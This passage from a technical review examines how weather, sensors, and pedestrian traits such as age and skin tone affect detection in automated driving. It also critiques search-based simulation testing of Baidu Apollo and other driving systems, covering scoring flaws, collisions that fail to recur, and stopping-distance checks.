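Real images of fog were scarce for years. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal list Foggy Driving (2018), which has 101 real images, and DAWN, which has 1,027 images of fog, rain, snow and sand. Researchers therefore added simulated fog to clear photographs. The best-known result is Foggy Cityscapes, also from 2018.

This method keeps the street and everyone in it the same, so any change in the score comes from the added weather. Li, Cao and colleagues added fog, darkness, rain and snow to 7,481 images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, at nine strengths each. Their strongest fog matches the 50-metre visibility in the earlier fog calculations. They scored three detectors on vehicles rather than people, using the F1 score, which penalises misses and false detections equally:

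F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false detections + misses)

In clear weather, YOLO11s scored highest at 0.78, followed by Faster R-CNN at 0.73 and RT-DETR-L at 0.70. In half-strength fog and the deepest darkness, the order reversed, with RT-DETR-L at 0.667, Faster R-CNN at 0.663 and YOLO11s at 0.643, just below the required 0.65. Across all 4,201 weather combinations, however, YOLO11s still met the requirement most often, in 3,007 cases, compared with 2,266 for Faster R-CNN and 489 for RT-DETR-L.

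Real recordings could hardly provide such a comparison, because fog and darkness do not increase in nine even steps while the street and traffic stay the same. But artificial weather added to recordings contains only the effects its programmers included, so it may leave out drops on the windscreen, headlamp glare on a wet road, or the hoods and umbrellas that change a pedestrian's outline. It is useful for finding which combinations of conditions harm a detector, but real recordings are needed to measure how often the detector misses people in actual bad weather.

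### Adding radar, lidar or thermal cameras

A second kind of sensor can help when the camera image is poor. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary camera with lidar, radar and a gated camera, which lights the scene with infrared pulses and records only light returning from a chosen range of distances. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, it outperformed nine other systems by up to 35 percent in daylight and 17 percent at night. At medium distances the gain was about 11 percent. A car braking from 80 km/h on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 61 metres to stop, so the long-range gain could decide whether it stops in time. At 50 km/h the car needs 27 metres, so the medium-range gain matters more.

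The comparison is with rival systems in the same conditions, so it does not show how much of the loss from bad weather the extra sensors recover. Existing systems that combine only a camera and lidar recover little of that loss. They did much worse in fog and snow than in clear weather, because fog and snow degrade the lidar data too. In fog, *SAMFusion* improved the average precision for cars by up to 4.6 points, or 5 percent.

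Radar can also locate obstacles in the dark. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* describes tests on a golf cart in which the camera only has to confirm what the radar reports. In the evening, most of the camera's confirmations were false. Raising the confirmation threshold to the value with the best overall balance increased precision across all lighting conditions from 66 to 84 percent, but the share of obstacles missed rose from under 1 percent to 18 percent. These figures exclude any pedestrians the radar missed, because the researchers checked only places where the radar had already reported something.

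Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off, so they do not depend on headlamps or street lights. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) combines thermal and ordinary images because ordinary images show texture more clearly by day and thermal images show a person's shape more clearly at night. The two cameras have different fields of view, and even a slight misalignment puts the same person in different places in the two images. *Bridging the RGB-IR Gap* (2026) shows five difficult scenes, chosen to illustrate its method, in which pedestrians are hard to make out in the ordinary image but stand out in infrared. These scenes cannot show how many more pedestrians a thermal camera would find on an ordinary night. Thermal cameras also add cost. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, which is to use thermal images to train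 a detector that needs only an ordinary camera in the car.

### Children, skin tone and clothing

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the detectors missed 47 percent of children and 27 percent of adults, and 39 percent of people with darker skin and 31 percent of people with lighter skin. King's College London publicized the findings in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

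The finding on children held up in the revised version of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, in which the detectors missed about 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults. The gap remained when the researchers removed up to four-fifths of the adults from the data to check whether the small number of children had distorted the comparison. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), which tested older detectors, found that all 24 of the best-performing methods missed a larger share of children than of adults.

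Size probably explains much of the gap, because children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. A child two-thirds as tall as an adult has to be a third closer to the camera to appear the same height. If a detector first finds the adult at 30 metres, it may find the child only at 20. On the wet road in the earlier stopping calculations, a car at 50 km/h would then stop for the adult but hit the child at 29 km/h. Brandao suggests that the gap also arises because children appear less often in the training images, and because they run and bend down more than adults do.

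The difference by skin tone almost disappeared in the revised study. Without rain, the detectors missed 25.5 percent of people with lighter skin and 25.9 percent of people with darker skin. In rain, the figures were 45.7 and 44.9 percent. The gap in the first version came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 39 percent of people with darker skin. The other six had an average gap of 0.2 percentage points in that version. In the revised figures for dry and rainy weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet no longer miss people with darker skin more often.

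The revised study no longer gives good support to the press release's general claim about skin tone, but skin tone may still have a smaller effect at night. The study found wider gaps at night than by day for age, gender and skin tone, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which precision in low light was 2.8 percent lower for people with darker skin.

In rain, the average miss rate rose from 18 to 29 percent for adults and from 39 to 51 percent for children. The figure for children in rain is very uncertain. Every detector's miss rate for them is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

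Posture also affects detection. With a threshold of 0.25, the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 22 percent of pedestrians on average. They missed people seen from the side 3 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6 points more often than people facing away. A person crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by 21 points, while hiding a part of the head raised it by 5. A parked car hides the legs of someone stepping out from behind it, so these pedestrians are among the hardest to detect, and they also leave the car the least time to brake.

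There is much less evidence on clothing. The fairness studies labelled age, gender and skin tone, but not what people wore. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) points out that most detectors recognise people by their shape, even detectors that combine ordinary and thermal images. A costume, long cape or large umbrella could therefore cause a miss, but this prediction is based on how detectors work, not on miss rates in street recordings. Experiments with reflective clothing have used test tracks rather than recorded data.

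### From missed images to collisions

A detector's miss rate is measured per image, and a car records many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one image, the tracker fills the gap by continuing the pedestrian's path from earlier images. The danger comes when the detector misses the same pedestrian in many consecutive images, so a 20 percent miss rate does not mean that the car will hit one in five pedestrians.

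*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops an object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, those 14 misses last 1.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 19 metres in that time, as much as its stopping distance on a dry road.

Suppose two detectors each have a miss rate of 20 percent. The first misses at random, independently in each image, so its chance of missing a pedestrian in 14 given images in a row is 0.2¹⁴, or about one in six billion. The second detects the same four out of five pedestrians in every image and never detects the others. Both get the same score in tests on single images, but a car using the second detector never brakes for one pedestrian in five.

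*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of a detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A dark coat on an unlit road stays dark from one image to the next, so a detector that misses the pedestrian once tends to miss them several times in a row. To estimate the risk of a collision, testers need recordings of the car's whole approach to a pedestrian and the length of the longest gap in detection during each approach.

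Simulations of a car following another vehicle support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), more frequent detection prevented more collisions, but only until the system detected the vehicle about 75 percent of the time. Even at a lower detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps in detection were short enough. In the lidar experiment described earlier, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

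*A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that typical scores give the same weight to missing a nearby pedestrian who is stepping into the road as to missing a distant object. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights each miss by the braking needed to avoid a collision. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a 0.5-second delay before braking, and the detector misses a pedestrian until they are 30 metres away, the car must decelerate at 4.2 m/s² to stop in time. At 20 metres it must decelerate at 7.4 m/s², and at 15 metres at 12 m/s², which is more than a car can achieve even on a dry road.

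### Do better scores on recordings mean better driving?

Some scores on recordings predict how well a car drives in a simulator. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) trained 16 detectors and connected each to the same driving software in CARLA. Detectors with higher average precision generally drove better. A score from the nuScenes dataset, which also measures errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed, predicted driving more accurately. Scores designed to measure how detection errors change the planned path were less accurate predictors than either, so weighting errors by their supposed importance does not necessarily make a better test.

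The results are less consistent for networks that do the whole driving task. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment with 45 driving models in which even the best scores on recordings only loosely predicted closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight newer systems. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant relation to driving quality in the simulator. A combined score for safety and progress correlated strongly with driving quality, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. The part of that score that counts collisions reached only 0.45, because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum, leaving little difference to rank them by.

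*iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a driving network and found that versions with better collision scores on recordings even tended to drive worse in the simulator. The researchers suspect that this happened because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. A real driver or pedestrian might slow down for it, but in a recording everyone follows the same path whatever the car does, so the planner can get a poor collision score for a manoeuvre that would have been safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives another reason why results from recordings and simulators can differ. A recording tests the software only in situations that the human driver got into, while in a closed-loop test the software's earlier mistakes can create situations that no recording contains.

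In closed-loop tests, collisions can be too rare to compare detectors. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested five detection set-ups in simulation, with 465 runs for each. It did not count a collision as preventable if it was a side or rear impact, or if the car had too little time to brake (less than about 2.7 seconds at 50 km/h). Each set-up had between two and eight preventable collisions. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so ranking detectors by their collisions would require many more runs, or scenarios chosen to make collisions more likely.

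## Searching a simulator for pedestrian collisions in Baidu Apollo

When collisions are rare, testers can run a simulator for hours and learn little. Search-based testing concentrates on the most dangerous scenarios. An optimisation algorithm runs a batch of scenarios, scores each for danger, makes altered copies of the most dangerous ones and repeats the process.

In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) used this method to test Baidu's Apollo 6.0 with a pedestrian crossing a street in the SVL simulator. They found about twice as many collisions as with randomly chosen scenarios. However, the simulator gave Apollo the pedestrian's exact position (ground-truth perception), so despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test whether Apollo detects people.

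### Earlier searches on driver-assistance systems

Researchers had already used the method on systems that assist a human driver. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tested PeVi, a camera system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. The researchers set the weather and road type by hand because their simulator, PreScan, did not let the search change them.

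The search minimised three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and a warning zone straight ahead of the car, and the shortest time to collision. It kept the scores separate and discarded a scenario only if another was at least as dangerous on all three and more dangerous on at least one. The car and the pedestrian both moved at constant speed, so PeVi could not affect the scores. The researchers then checked whether PeVi had detected the pedestrian in the risky encounters the search found. In some cases it missed a pedestrian directly ahead or detected them only just before the collision. The company's engineers had not found these cases by hand.

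Each simulation took about two minutes. To save time, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores and skipped scenarios that were unlikely to rank among the best. This cut the number of simulations per round from 10 to 7.9. But training the networks took 1,000 simulations, or about 33 hours, while each search lasted two and a half hours. The networks save time overall only if testers reuse them for many searches.

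In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the same group tested a PAEB system with a search that also varied rain, snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road. Every few rounds, the program built a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no conditions that separates dangerous scenarios from harmless ones, and then searched within the ranges of values the tree had marked as dangerous. In 15 searches of 24 hours each, this method found 731 distinct dangerous scenarios, compared with 411 for the same search without the tree.

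Most of the danger was on curved roads, where a pedestrian enters the camera's field of view late. One dangerous set of conditions combined bends with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, car speeds above about 36 km/h and slow pedestrians. Some of these cases would seldom occur on a real street, because taking a bend with a 15-metre radius at 36 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of 6.7 m/s², far more than most drivers would accept.

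Neither of the two regions that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe in detail includes a condition on the weather. Fog could still have been a hazard, because a scenario counted as dangerous only if the system recognised the pedestrian with more than 50 percent certainty and the car still hit them at over 30 km/h. If fog had hidden the pedestrian completely, the collision would not have counted.

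### How the Apollo search worked

Ebadi and colleagues entered their search in a 2021 competition for testing self-driving software. They started with a single scene on an existing map. Apollo drove the car towards a destination while a pedestrian crossed from the right along a path of fixed points, called waypoints. Their program, ScenarioGenerator, then changed:

- the position of each waypoint
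- the speed and colour of each road user
- the time of day
- rain, fog, wetness, cloud and road damage

The program stored each setting as a number *N* between −1 and 1, and converted it to a real value with the formula

S = (N + 1) × (max − min) / 2 + min

where *min* and *max* are the limits of the range. If the time of day can vary from 7:00 to 17:00, an *N* of 0.5 gives 1.5 × 10 / 2 + 7 = 14.5, or 14:30. (The paper's own example gives 14:00 because it uses 5 instead of 7 as the lower limit.) If a waypoint can move up to 2 metres either way, the same *N* moves it by 1 metre. The common scale lets the algorithm change every setting in the same way, whether it represents metres, hours or fog.

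After each run, the program calculated a score *E*, with lower scores meaning more danger:

E = summed distance − journey length − 1,000 × number of collisions

The summed distance is the distance between the car and the other road users, added up over every time step. The journey length is the straight-line distance between the car's first and last positions. Subtracting it penalises scenarios in which the car hardly moves. A run with a summed distance of 150, a journey of 30 metres and one collision would score 150 − 30 − 1,000 = −880.

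The search itself was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. The program creates a batch of random scenarios, runs them and calculates *E* for each.
2. It picks a few scenarios at random and copies the one with the lowest *E*. It repeats this until it has a new batch.
3. It gives each copy a 95 percent chance of mutation, which shifts some of the numbers at random within their limits.
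4. It runs and scores the new batch, then returns to step 2.

Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parent scenarios. Ebadi and colleagues left it out because it might disturb the order of the settings. That reason is not entirely convincing, since crossover can keep that order by swapping values between matching positions, and the 2016 and 2018 searches both used it. But mixing waypoints from two paths could produce an unnatural zigzag.

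Each run took about 10 seconds, and the researchers limited the search to 200 runs (for example, 20 batches of 10), so the whole search took a little over half an hour.

### Twice as many collisions

The genetic search produced twice as many collisions as random testing with the same number of runs. Ebadi and colleagues plotted the counts on a chart that ends at 20, so the search found at most about 20 collisions and random testing at most about 10. If the two methods were equally good and each search was done only once, a split of 20 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers averaged their results over repeated experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they do not state how many they ran.

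They also measured how much the collisions differed from one another, because finding the same failure 20 times is of little use. They treated each scenario's settings as a point in space and calculated the distance between every pair:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between settings)

Every setting is on the scale from −1 to 1, so these distances are not in metres. Each collision's average distance to all the others ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic search and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

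The higher figures do not necessarily mean that the search found more kinds of failure. Apollo received the pedestrian's position directly, so the pedestrian's colour (three numbers), the time of day, rain, fog and cloud could not affect what it detected. Two collisions with the same walking path and speed, but random values for those seven numbers, would be about 2.1 apart on average, even though Apollo had faced the same situation twice. A better measure would compare what happened in the collisions, such as the car's speed, the point of contact and whether Apollo had started to brake.

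The search produced more variety than random testing, which is also odd, because random values already cover the whole of each range and selection normally makes scenarios more alike. The extra variety may have arisen because mutation pushed many settings towards their limits, where two values can differ by as much as 2.

### Rain, fog and darkness could not hide the pedestrian

The simulator gave Apollo the pedestrian's position, so Apollo's detector never had to find the pedestrian in a camera image or lidar point cloud. One of the collisions Ebadi and colleagues illustrate happened on a rainy night, but the rain and darkness could not have delayed detection.

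The search therefore could not find collisions caused by late detection. In the earlier stopping calculations, the timing of detection often determined whether the car hit the pedestrian, so the search probably missed many dangerous scenarios.

Ground-truth perception does let engineers rule out the detector as the cause of a collision. If Apollo receives the pedestrian's exact position and still hits them when it had room to stop, the fault must lie in prediction, planning, control or the connection to the simulator.

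A wet road could still have mattered if it reduced the tyres' grip. According to SVL Simulator's *Python API Guide*, testers can set rain, fog, wetness, cloudiness and road damage to any value between 0 and 1. The guide covers how the time of day changes the sun's position and the lighting, but not whether wetness affects grip. It is therefore unknown whether the simulated car needed more room to stop on a wet road.

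Testers could check whether wetness affects braking in any simulator by braking the car from the same speed with wetness set to 0 and then to 1. From 50 km/h, a fall in the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 should add about 7 metres to the braking distance. If the distance did not change, the simulator would still be using dry-road friction for a road that looks wet.

### How the score could reward the wrong runs

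Adding up the distance at every time step is a problem because a long run has more distances to add than a short one. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 metre to the side of the car's path, the car starts 30 metres away, and the simulator records the distance every half second. In one run, the car creeps forward 5 metres and the run ends. In another, it drives at 18 km/h and passes within 1 metre of the pedestrian.

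| | Short run | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.5 s | 8 s |
| Closest distance | 25 m | 1 m |
| Summed distance | 165 | 222 |
| Journey length | 5 m | 40 m |
| Score *E* | 160 | 182 |

The short run has the lower score, so the algorithm would treat it as more dangerous and copy it more often, although the car never came within 25 metres of the pedestrian.

The search can also go wrong when runs are equally long. Suppose both runs last 12 seconds. A car that approaches at the same speed, stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian and waits there scores about 208. The car in the near miss drives on, adding ever larger distances to its total, and scores 332, so the algorithm would favour the safe stop.

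The smallest distance during the run avoids both problems. It is 25 metres for the short run, 3 metres for the safe stop and 1 metre for the near miss. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used this measure in 2016, and kept distance and time to collision as separate scores because the two have different units. Ebadi and colleagues merged their three measures, arguing that the three did not conflict, but a longer journey usually increases the summed distance.

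This flaw matters most before the search finds its first collision, when the algorithm has only the distances to guide it. After that, the 1,000 points for a collision probably placed almost every collision ahead of the runs without one, because the summed distance in runs with collisions averaged below 400. If random scenarios caused a collision 5 percent of the time, about 60 percent of searches would have no collision in their first batch of 10.

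The summed distance also makes another of the study's findings hard to interpret. The sum was slightly higher in collisions from the genetic search than in those from random testing. Ebadi and colleagues suggest that the collisions from the genetic search may be more interesting, since a car farther from the pedestrian has more time to react. But longer runs would also produce a higher sum.

### Collisions that did not happen again

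When the researchers replayed the scenarios, many of the collisions did not recur. The same settings often gave different results, and the researchers attribute this variation mainly to Apollo. The simulations also became slower and less responsive as the number of runs grew, probably because the computer was overloaded.

The simulator has a random seed, a number that testers can fix to make random events repeat. According to SVL Simulator, the seed controls the behaviour of other vehicles and the appearance of rain. It does not control the timing inside Apollo, whose modules run as separate processes and exchange messages. If a message arrives slightly later in one run than in another, the car may brake later too.

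A small change in timing can prevent a collision. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a path 1.8 metres wide in 1.3 seconds. If Apollo sets off 1.5 seconds later in a replay, the pedestrian may have left the car's path by the time the car arrives. Testers can reduce this problem in SVL by making the pedestrian wait at a waypoint until the car comes within a set distance.

A collision that happens only sometimes can still reveal a real danger. If Apollo hits the pedestrian in one out of every ten runs of a scenario, there is a 90 percent chance of no collision in one replay and a 35 percent chance of none in ten. A single replay without a collision is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe. But if the collision happened because the simulator responded slowly, it might never happen in a real car.

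A chance collision can also mislead the search, because each scenario runs only once and keeps the score from that run. The collision adds 1,000 points to the scenario's score, which makes it the likely parent of many later scenarios. The algorithm may then use many of its runs on scenarios that are no more dangerous than the rest.

Testers can deal with this by replaying each collision several times and reporting how often it recurs. Replaying 20 collisions ten times each would take 200 runs, as many as the search itself. Testers could then compare the genetic search with random testing by counting only the collisions that recur in, say, at least half of the replays. The published result counts every collision, whether or not it recurs, so the search's advantage in finding repeatable failures could be larger or smaller than two to one.

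### Which collisions were Apollo's fault?

Ebadi and colleagues counted any crash between the car and the pedestrian as a failure. They did not check whether Apollo could have avoided the crash or whether the pedestrian had walked into the side of the car.

Testers could use the stopping-distance formula to remove some of the unavoidable cases. A car travelling at 30 km/h with a half-second delay needs 8.6 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. If a pedestrian steps into its path 6 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. At 15 metres, the car has enough room to stop, so a collision would point to a fault in the software. In some cases between these, the car could have stopped only if it had slowed down earlier. A cautious driver might have slowed down on seeing someone walk towards the kerb, and testers can reasonably expect the same of Apollo because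 it controls the car throughout the trip.

The search also gave every collision a fixed 1,000 points, regardless of impact speed. Monfort and Mueller's injury curve puts the average pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 2 percent at 5 km/h and 44 percent at 45 km/h. The Apollo study does not report impact speeds. Scoring collisions in proportion to injury risk would focus the search on those that do the most harm.

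The simulator already provided most of the data for such checks. When two objects collide, SVL reports what they were and where they made contact. Testers can also read the car's position and speed. They could use this data to distinguish a pedestrian struck by the front bumper from one who walked into a door, and a collision with a moving car from one with a stationary car.

The study also covers only one scenario, in which a single pedestrian crosses from the right at one location. The researchers expect their way of coding scenarios to work for more complex scenes, but they did not test this. The results therefore do not show how Apollo would respond to someone who crosses from the left, stops halfway or walks out while the car is turning.

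### What happened to SVL, and how search methods changed

LG Electronics ended active development of its SVL simulator in January 2022. Users normally signed in to an online account to get maps and vehicles, so repeating the Apollo study exactly would now be difficult. Baidu has released several versions of Apollo since 6.0, and the 2021 collisions are weak evidence of how those versions drive.

Later methods address some of the study's weaknesses. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) run the search in several simulators together, so that it depends less on any one simulator's quirks. This search found more valid failures on average and found the first one sooner. Testers still need to replay each failure, because driving software like Apollo can behave differently from run to run even in the same simulator.

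*Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* describes two further methods, SAMOTA and MORLAT. SAMOTA pursues many test objectives at once instead of merging them into a single score, and uses fast prediction models to reduce the number of slow simulations. MORLAT changes the surroundings during a run, whereas weather and lighting often stay the same throughout a simulation. With MORLAT, a car could drive into fog just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, but this would test detection only if the driving software received simulated sensor data.

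A search can also target one cause of failure. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for failures that occur when a car's functions interfere with each other. For instance, a function that maintains the car's speed might conflict with one that brakes for pedestrians. Such a search makes failures easier to diagnose than a count of collisions does.

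In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a scenario twice, with one change whose effect is known in advance, and checks whether the result changes as expected. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) combines this method with search. Metamorphic testing can reveal a fault without requiring testers to decide who caused a collision. In the Apollo experiment, changing only the colour of the pedestrian's clothes should have made no difference, because Apollo received no camera image. If some of these pairs of runs had ended differently, with a collision in only one run, they would have shown how much of the result was due to chance.

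## Simulated pedestrian collisions in other driving systems

In the 2021 Apollo search, the simulator gave the software the pedestrian's exact position, so detection could not fail. Most later studies run a real detector on simulated camera images or lidar data, so the software can miss a pedestrian or detect them too late to stop.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) searched for scenes in which a later version of Apollo fails to detect people and vehicles. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed pedestrians to step out in front of cars driven by four learned networks. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a car's camera detects hidden people early enough, and how much roadside cameras would help. Two other studies cover emergency brakes that back up a main driving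 system. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* uses a lidar-based monitor, while Hiratsuka and colleagues added a camera-based brake to a learned driver.

| Study | System and simulator | Detector | People in the test | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 in SVL | Apollo's own, for camera and lidar | move at a set speed | number, position, speed and direction of road users | 8 collisions after 1,200 short runs |
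| Li, Zhao and colleagues | four driving networks in AETHER | built into each network | step out at a set moment | time until the car arrives | networks hit about 1 in 5 pedestrians |
| Gamerdinger and colleagues | camera detector on images from CARLA | Faster R-CNN | cross or ride at a set speed | car's speed, line of sight, camera position | car alone avoids 66% of collisions with a hidden pedestrian |
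| *Corridor-Based Monitoring* | braking monitor in its own simulation | none; positions with added errors | cross at constant speed | speeds and timing | brakes in 76% of avoidable collisions |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues | learned driver in AlpaSim | RT-DETRv2 | mixed traffic, mostly vehicles | emergency brake on or off | scenes with at-fault collisions fall from 34 to 11 of 150 |

These results cannot be used to rank the systems, because each study set its own level of danger for its scenes. None of the systems is a commercially available PAEB product, and none of the five studies compared weather conditions.

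### Apollo with its detectors switched on

Pham and colleagues' method, SimsV, starts with ten scenes, each with one randomly placed road user or animal. It picks a scene and makes one random change: it adds, removes, moves or turns a road user, swaps two of them, or changes a speed. Apollo then drives through the new scene for five seconds. If the new scene meets the search's target better than the old one, SimsV keeps it and changes it further.

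The researchers tried two targets. In 300 runs, they aimed to increase the number of road users that Apollo missed. In another 900, they aimed to activate parts of Apollo's neural networks that the previous scene had not activated, since unfamiliar activity may expose untested behaviour. They split these 900 runs equally between the camera, the lidar and both together.

With both sensors and the second target, Apollo detected vehicles in 80 percent of frames in the median run, but pedestrians in only 30 percent. In many runs it detected no pedestrians. Some of these misses were harmless, because the road users could be up to 56 metres away and many stood to the side of the car. Apollo 7.0 also uses radar, which SVL could not simulate for Apollo, so the full system might have missed fewer road users.

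The researchers then picked the runs that looked most dangerous and let them continue for up to 45 seconds. Eight ended in a collision. Most of the 1,200 runs stopped after five seconds, so 8 in 1,200 is not a collision rate. Later searches of Apollo have not always included pedestrians. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the other vehicles and found up to 12 types of collision in a single search.

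### Stepping out 0.5 to 6 seconds ahead of the car

AETHER rebuilds a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene and renders new camera images and lidar data from wherever the car goes. Four research networks, UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion, drove the simulated car. Each plans a path directly from sensor data, without being given the positions of other road users.

Li, Zhao and colleagues first let each network drive with nobody crossing, and kept the scenes it drove safely. They then placed a person on the path the car had taken, either a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s or a rider, such as a cyclist, moving at 4 m/s. The person entered the lane when the car was between 0.5 and 6 seconds away. The researchers tested nine timings in this range, running each once per scene.

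UniAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion hit people only at the two shortest timings. VAD hit half the people who stepped out 2 seconds ahead and some who stepped out up to 4 seconds ahead.

The stopping formula helps to distinguish software failures from tests that no software could pass. The simulated car can brake at 8 m/s², so with 2 seconds of warning and a half-second delay before braking, it can stop from up to 86 km/h. VAD's collisions at 2 seconds were therefore almost certainly avoidable. With 0.5 seconds of warning, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes act, so a collision at that timing is weak evidence of bad software.

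The samples are small. VAD drove only four suitable scenes, which gives eight runs at each timing, so "half" means four collisions. GaussianFusion had two suitable scenes for pedestrians and one for riders.

People seldom step out at the shortest timings. Li, Zhao and colleagues fitted a model of when pedestrians enter the road to 1,138 recorded crossings. It gives the chance of stepping out during a short time Δ*t* as

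chance = 1 − exp(−λ × Δt)

Each extra second before the next vehicle arrives raises λ by 22 percent, and a marked crossing raises it by 86 percent. The recordings include 92 moments when someone who later crossed had a vehicle less than 2 seconds away, and nobody stepped out at any of them. With so few moments, the true share of people who step out could still be a few percent, and a distracted adult or a running child may behave differently. VAD's failures at 2 to 4 seconds are more worrying, because people do accept gaps of that length.

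The way people moved after stepping out made little difference. The networks hit 16 percent of pedestrians who followed a fixed script and 20 percent of those who could hurry, hesitate or turn back. For riders, the figures were 14 percent with the script and 7 percent without it. With 117 pedestrian runs and 108 rider runs of each kind, both differences could be due to chance. Behaviour matters more when the simulated pedestrian also decides when to cross. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), CARLA's standard walker collided with vehicles in 23.3 percent of runs, compared with 7.5 percent for a model designed to behave more like people.

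The behaviour of other traffic can change the collision count even more. In a wider test on 55 scenes, Li, Zhao and colleagues ran 656 pairs of drives. In the first drive of each pair, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car did. In the second, they braked when the car was in their way. Collisions that were not the car's fault fell from 195 to 9, because the vehicles behind no longer drove into it. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but this increase could be due to chance. These counts cover all road users, and the paper has no separate figure for pedestrians.

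### People hidden behind parked vehicles and walls

Gamerdinger and colleagues took three scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In one, a pedestrian walks out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. In another, a cyclist rides out from behind a wall at 15 km/h. In the third, a cyclist rides ahead of the car in the same direction. The car's speed ranged from 20 to 60 km/h.

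The researchers recorded images from the car and from 12 roadside cameras about 7 metres above a junction, then ran the detector on the recordings, so the detector did not control the car. They calculated whether braking at the moment of detection would have prevented the collision. Detection had to last for three consecutive images, at ten images a second, and the calculation added 25 milliseconds for processing and communication.

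| Scenario | Images in which the car detected the person | Collisions avoided, car alone | Collisions avoided, best roadside camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind parked vehicles | 14% | 66% | 100% |
| Cyclist behind a wall | 5% | 33% | 100% |
| Cyclist ahead in full view | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The same detector processed all these images, so the large differences come mainly from the line of sight. At a car speed of 55 km/h, the car's own camera detected the pedestrian too late to avoid the collision, while four roadside cameras detected them in nearly every image. However, four of the 12 roadside cameras prevented no pedestrian collisions, because they pointed at the approach roads.

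A hidden pedestrian is at greater risk when the car is moving faster. The researchers assumed braking at 7.72 m/s², so the car must start to brake 0.36 seconds before impact at 20 km/h and 1.08 seconds before impact at 60 km/h. The pedestrian walks 0.5 metres in the shorter time and 1.5 metres in the longer. At 60 km/h, the camera therefore has to detect the pedestrian a metre farther from the point of impact, where a parked car is more likely to hide them.

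The calculation leaves out the time the brakes need to build pressure, and it assumes that every message from the roadside arrives. A real system would probably prevent fewer collisions.

A car can slow down before it reaches a hidden area without any roadside equipment. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) tests a controller designed to do this in CARLA, with pedestrians who emerge at random times. The test uses the positions of the car and the pedestrian to determine whether one can see the other, so it covers the choice of speed but not pedestrian detection.

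### Missed and false braking in backup systems

The corridor-based monitor receives the main driving system's planned path and watches only the strip of road that the car is about to cover. In each of 200,000 simulated crossings, the car travelled at 3 to 30 km/h and the pedestrian at 0.5 to 3 m/s. The researchers ran each crossing three times:

1. Without braking, to find out whether the car would hit the pedestrian.
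2. With an ideal brake that acts as soon as a lidar scan shows the pedestrian in the strip, to find out whether the collision was avoidable.
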